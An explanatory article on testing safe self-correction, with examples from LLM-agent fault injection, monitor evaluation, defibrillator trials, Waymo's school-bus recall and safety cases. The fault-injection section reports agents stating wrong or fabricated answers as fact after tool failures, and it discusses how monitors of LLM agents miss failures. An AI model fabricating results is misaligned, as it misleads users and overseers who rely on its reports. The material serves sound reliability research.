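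## How to test a claim that a system corrects itself safely

A claim that a system corrects itself safely combines several claims, and each needs its own measurement, as in *Incident-Arena*.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of real faults that trigger a correction |
| False triggers | How often the system intervenes when nothing is wrong, per decision or per hour |
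| Time to act | The delay between a fault and its correction, compared with the time available before harm |
| Repair | The share of faults that disappear after the correction and do not return |
| New harm | Damage or further faults that the correction causes |
| Net result | The final outcome compared with the outcome if the system had not intervened |

A developer can make a bad system look good by reporting only how many faults its monitor detects, since a monitor that always triggers detects every fault. Reporting only false triggers can mislead in the same way, because a monitor that never triggers has none.

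*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) covers most of the list for language-model agents that use tools. A statistical monitor detected 54% of failed runs and triggered on 17% of healthy ones. A much simpler program, which recalculated each agent's stated total from the data the agent had received, caught 60% of failures and triggered on none of 63 healthy runs.

Software then rolled each flagged run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and reran it from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. As a control, Dubey also reran failed runs without this correction, which rescued 16%. A language model's output varies between attempts, so about a third of the apparent benefit would have come from trying again.

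Time to act can mislead if it is measured only on the faults that the monitor caught. When another of Dubey's checks responded, it nearly always did so within one step, but it missed more than half of the corrupted data in the test.

New harm often comes from repeating an action. If an agent updates a customer's support ticket but crashes before recording the update, it may make the same update again after restarting. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately caused such crashes. Simple designs repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller design never repeated it, because each action had an identity that let the receiving system recognise a repeat.

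Xu then switched off the step in which the software checks with the receiving system whether the action went through. The software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that happened just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. A test that counted only repeats would have given this version a perfect score. The full design was much slower than the simplest one, completing about a seventh as much work in the same time.

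The net result of a correction is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers can estimate it by branching a case at its first error, as in the audit of clinical agents, or by randomising when the system intervenes.

### Injecting faults

Real faults are usually too rare to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They break one part of a working system at a known moment and record what happens. They also repeat the test under the same conditions without the fault, to check for false triggers, where the system makes a correction although nothing is wrong.

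In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents built on four language models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, then made a tool fail partway through. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs, they gave no result or reported that they couldn't get the data. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

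The kind of fault explained more of the false answers than the choice of model did. Agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs when a tool refused access, and in 38.3% when it returned plausible but incomplete data. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A tester who injected only error messages would have missed most of this problem.

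Adding a monitor raised the rate of right answers to 56.3% and cut false ones to 10.8%. An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. It was nearly useless, because 46 of its 118 rejections were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version mostly uses ordinary code to compare the figures in an answer with the data the tools returned. That comparison alone would still pass the $32,000 answer, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Catching the error requires a source that the fault has not affected, such as a separate count of the rows.

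Testers also have to confirm that each fault took effect, because a run the fault didn't affect is not evidence that the system can recover from it. In another 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The incomplete-data fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the query returned only one row.

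How testers judge the outcome also matters. Two language models agreed on 94% of runs when they compared each final answer with the known correct one, but on only 67% when they sorted failures into detailed types, such as drifting off the task or retrying endlessly.

A system's own report of success is a poor measure of whether it succeeded. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) describes how OpenStack, software for running cloud services, can report that it has attached a storage volume when the volume is unusable. The paper's tests therefore write data to the volume and read it back.

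### Faults that nobody imagined

The main weakness of fault injection is that testers inject only the faults they have thought of. A designer who thinks of a fault will usually build a defence against it, so a test that injects the same faults partly measures whether the designer remembered them all.

De Rosa and colleagues compared faults from a hand-written catalogue with faults written by two language models they had trained on about 5,000 real bugs. In 20 functions of OpenStack's computing service that all three methods had altered, the catalogue's faults caused one crash at start-up and seven silent failures, in which the service reported success but left something broken. One model's faults caused six crashes and two silent failures, and the other's caused five crashes and four silent failures. The numbers are small, but a monitor that detected crashes well but silent failures poorly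 would look much better against the models' faults than against the catalogue's.

Using both methods covers more ground. It still leaves out whatever is missing from both the catalogue and the record of past bugs.

Dubey's results suggest that monitors can perform much worse on natural failures than on injected faults. The statistical monitors caught many injected faults, including between 48% and 100% of endless loops, depending on the set of runs. On failures that arose naturally, they caught only one of three fabricated answers, though three is far too few to give a rate, and their scores did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. A monitor calibrated on one language model and then used with another also triggered on 75% of healthy runs, and it worked again once Dubey recalibrated it. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and a system needs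 retesting when its model changes.

Developers can reduce the problem by having people who did not design the monitor choose the faults and keep them secret until the test. Developers can also replay real incidents, including ones from other companies. These methods don't test for faults that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep measuring after release.

### How many trials are enough

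A run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
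|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The surgical robot SRT-H completed its task on all eight gallbladders, but its failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The same calculation applies to false triggers. Dubey's simple program had none in 63 healthy runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 4.6%. It also had none in 64 later runs, which lowers the bound to 2.3% when the two sets are combined. To show the 99.99% specificity in the earlier base-rate example, a developer would need about 30,000 sound decisions without a false trigger.

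Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes nearly six years. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. The system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in a million trials on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure, while one that fails once in 10 million has a 74% chance.

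The trials must also be independent. Xu recorded 7,513 trials on each of two computer platforms, but all of them reused the same 96 language model responses, which proposed only 42 distinct actions. If 200 trials were independent and none produced a repeated action, the upper bound on the rate of repeated actions would be 1.5%. If the result depended only on which action the model had proposed, those 200 trials would count as at most 42 independent ones, and the bound would be about 7%.

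Splitting the claim into two parts reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a developer shows that faults occur in fewer than one in 1,000 operations, and that the correction fails for fewer than one in 1,000 faults. Uncorrected faults then occur in fewer than one in a million operations. Each part takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure, although the confidence that both bounds hold drops to about 90%.

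However, the second 3,000 trials would have to use injected faults, which usually break one thing at a time. The cause of a real failure may also break the monitor. In the Cruise crash, the software lost track of the pedestrian, which also caused an error in the collision detector. Injecting 3,000 isolated sensor faults might never reproduce that combination.

Simulation can supply millions of trials, but the simulator's errors affect all of them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) concludes that nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate the reliability of an autonomous vehicle. The paper favours run-time assurance partly for this reason, though the assumptions behind run-time assurance proofs still need testing.

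### Randomising the trigger

A randomised trial can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, because it compares what happened to people in each group instead of checking only for expected faults. MADIT-RIT, a large trial of implanted defibrillators, tested when the device should begin an automatic correction.

The device monitors the heart and automatically treats dangerously fast rhythms with a rapid series of small pulses, known as antitachycardia pacing, or a strong shock. Some fast rhythms are harmless, and treating one counts as a false trigger. The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All had received the device, or a version that also coordinates the heartbeat, as a precaution. Arthur Moss and colleagues published the main results in 2012.

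| Setting | When treatment begins | Patients | Had inappropriate treatment | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 514 | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 500 | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 486 | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

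Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate treatment. Deaths in the high-rate group were about half those in the conventional group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The smaller reduction in deaths in the delayed group could be due to chance.

One possible explanation for why the device saved more lives when it intervened less is that many fast rhythms stop by themselves. In the conventional group, 22% of patients received treatments that doctors classed as appropriate, compared with 9% in the high-rate group and 6% in the delayed group. Randomisation should have made the groups' hearts similar, so many of the extra treatments in the conventional group were probably for rhythms that would have ended anyway. Waiting gives these rhythms time to end, and a higher threshold excludes slower rhythms, which are less likely to be deadly.

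Treatment can also do harm. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, found that patients had 2.6 times the risk of death after inappropriate treatment and 6.3 times the risk after an appropriate shock. These figures don't prove that the treatments raised the risk, because patients with failing hearts are more likely both to need a shock and to die. Patients who received only appropriate pacing had no clear increase in risk, but the estimate was very imprecise.

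The comparison between settings is much better evidence because patients were assigned to them at random. After adjusting for the treatments each patient had received, Ruwald and colleagues still found twice the risk of death with the conventional setting as with the high-rate one. The shocks and pacing may therefore not explain the whole difference. With only 71 deaths, the trial was too small to establish why the risk differed, but it gave good grounds for changing the setting.

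In the threshold rule, waiting raises *p*, because a rhythm that has lasted a minute is less likely to stop by itself. Waiting also reduces C_avoided, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping can't wait a minute. The delayed setting balanced these two effects by shortening the wait as the heart rate rose.

Waiting longer carries risks that the averages may not show. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024) warn in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* that settings of this kind may make a device more likely to miss ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. They describe an added safeguard that uses a second electrical signal when the usual one is too weak.

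Doctors have reported bad outcomes in patients whose implanted defibrillators had the settings that experts recommended in 2015. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the advice but gave more weight to trials and large registries than to individual reports. They point out that a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it, while doctors record in detail any dangerous rhythm that the device misses. A designer who responded only to incident reports would therefore keep making the device intervene more readily, and might kill more people.

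Operators of other systems could run similar trials where waiting is safe. A network operator might randomly delay some minor repairs by five minutes and count how many faults clear by themselves. All three groups in MADIT-RIT had a working defibrillator, so the trial compared triggers without leaving anyone unprotected. The trial also relied on deaths being fairly common, because 1,500 people would be too few to measure a one-in-a-million risk.

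### Did Waymo's school-bus fix work?

Testing has to continue after release because cars on the road meet situations that developers did not stage in tests. In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly for school buses but drove on too early.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA attributes the problem to a feature meant to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been harmless until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way and needing to move. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it described as successful validation. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

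The school district in Austin, Texas, offered Waymo a more realistic test that December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session with seven buses and two Waymo cars, after which the district recorded two or three more violations. A short test can easily miss a rare fault. If the cars failed once in every 1,000 encounters, they would have a 90% chance of passing 100 staged encounters without a failure. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said its cars met thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, the same failure rate would produce two violations every week.

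On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

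The incidents after the fix show that Waymo's cars still sometimes broke the law, but the fact that most incidents came after it doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the three school months before a fix and 60 in the ten after it. The monthly number would have fallen from about 13 to 6, even though most incidents came after the fix. If the fleet had grown, the fall per encounter with a school bus would be larger. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

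Waymo's reply has a similar gap. Citations depend on which buses have cameras and on whether the police send a ticket, so some violations may not lead to citations. NHTSA needs the number of encounters, the number of violations and the software version for each.

The Austin figures are hard to use for comparing Waymo with human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo. An assistant police chief said that about 98% of those who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second. Waymo's fleet meets far more school buses than one person does, so a second ticket is weaker evidence against the company than it would be against a single driver. But the cars share their software, so Waymo could correct all of them after a single mistake.

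The violations may also have had different causes. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January, two months after the fix. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

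The new software may have worked as intended that morning, since the car did stop. The person responsible for settling uncertain cases made the mistake. Waiting beside a school bus takes a minute or two and leaving early could kill a child, so a single "No" should not have been enough to release the car while a stop arm was visible to its cameras. Requiring a second assistant's answer, or making the car wait until the arm folded away, would have been safer.

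Waymo updated its cars gradually over 12 days, so it could have learned more by choosing at random which cars to update first and comparing updated cars with those not yet updated on the same roads. But at a rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, it would have expected only about three during the rollout. Counting near-violations, such as a car starting to creep forward, would have given it more events to compare.

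### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It connects test results to the claim and exposes the assumptions in between. An invented one for school buses might claim that a driverless car stays stopped until the bus is finished, and support this with four narrower claims:

- The car recognises school buses and their signals. Footage from the buses' own cameras could test this.
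- No other driving rule makes the car leave early. The developer would test the rules together after every software release.
- A remote assistant cannot release the car by mistake. Assistants could answer questions about recorded encounters, so that the developer knows their error rate.
- The developer would find out about a failure quickly. Testers could check how many violations on the buses' cameras also appear in the developer's records.

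The August 2025 release contradicted the claim about other driving rules, and the January incident contradicted the one about remote assistants. Testing only the car's vision would have found neither problem. Zheng and colleagues suggest recording the conditions each component relies on and the behavior it guarantees, then updating those records whenever the model, its training data or its surroundings change. Such records might have prompted Waymo to recheck the feature for making way when it changed the software's predictions.

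A safety case can also become paperwork that defends a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. A reviewer should look for evidence that would prove the safety case wrong, and should not work for the people who wrote it.

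### Standards and the law

Several standards describe what such an argument should cover. ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance in aircraft. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment and measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption. It does not set a pass mark for safety.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from an inadequate design that is working as intended. Exponent found no breakdown in the Cruise robotaxi, so that crash belongs mainly under ISO 21448. Meeting a standard shows that a company followed a sensible process, but testing a safety claim still requires the numbers on false triggers and new harm.

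The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI in many medical devices and AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure. Developers must test these systems against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand, build in automatic logging and monitor performance after sale. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but doesn't require them.

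The Act's rules on human oversight require designs that let people understand a system's limits, notice odd behavior, and ignore or reverse its output. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. This is hard to achieve with an insulin pump, because stopping the insulin is safe only for a while. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each correction, so a system may act first if its overseers can step in effectively.

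These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws, which the EU must align with the Act's requirements as it updates them. The Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An insulin pump that stops whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit could therefore fall outside it, even though a false trigger would still cut off the wearer's insulin.
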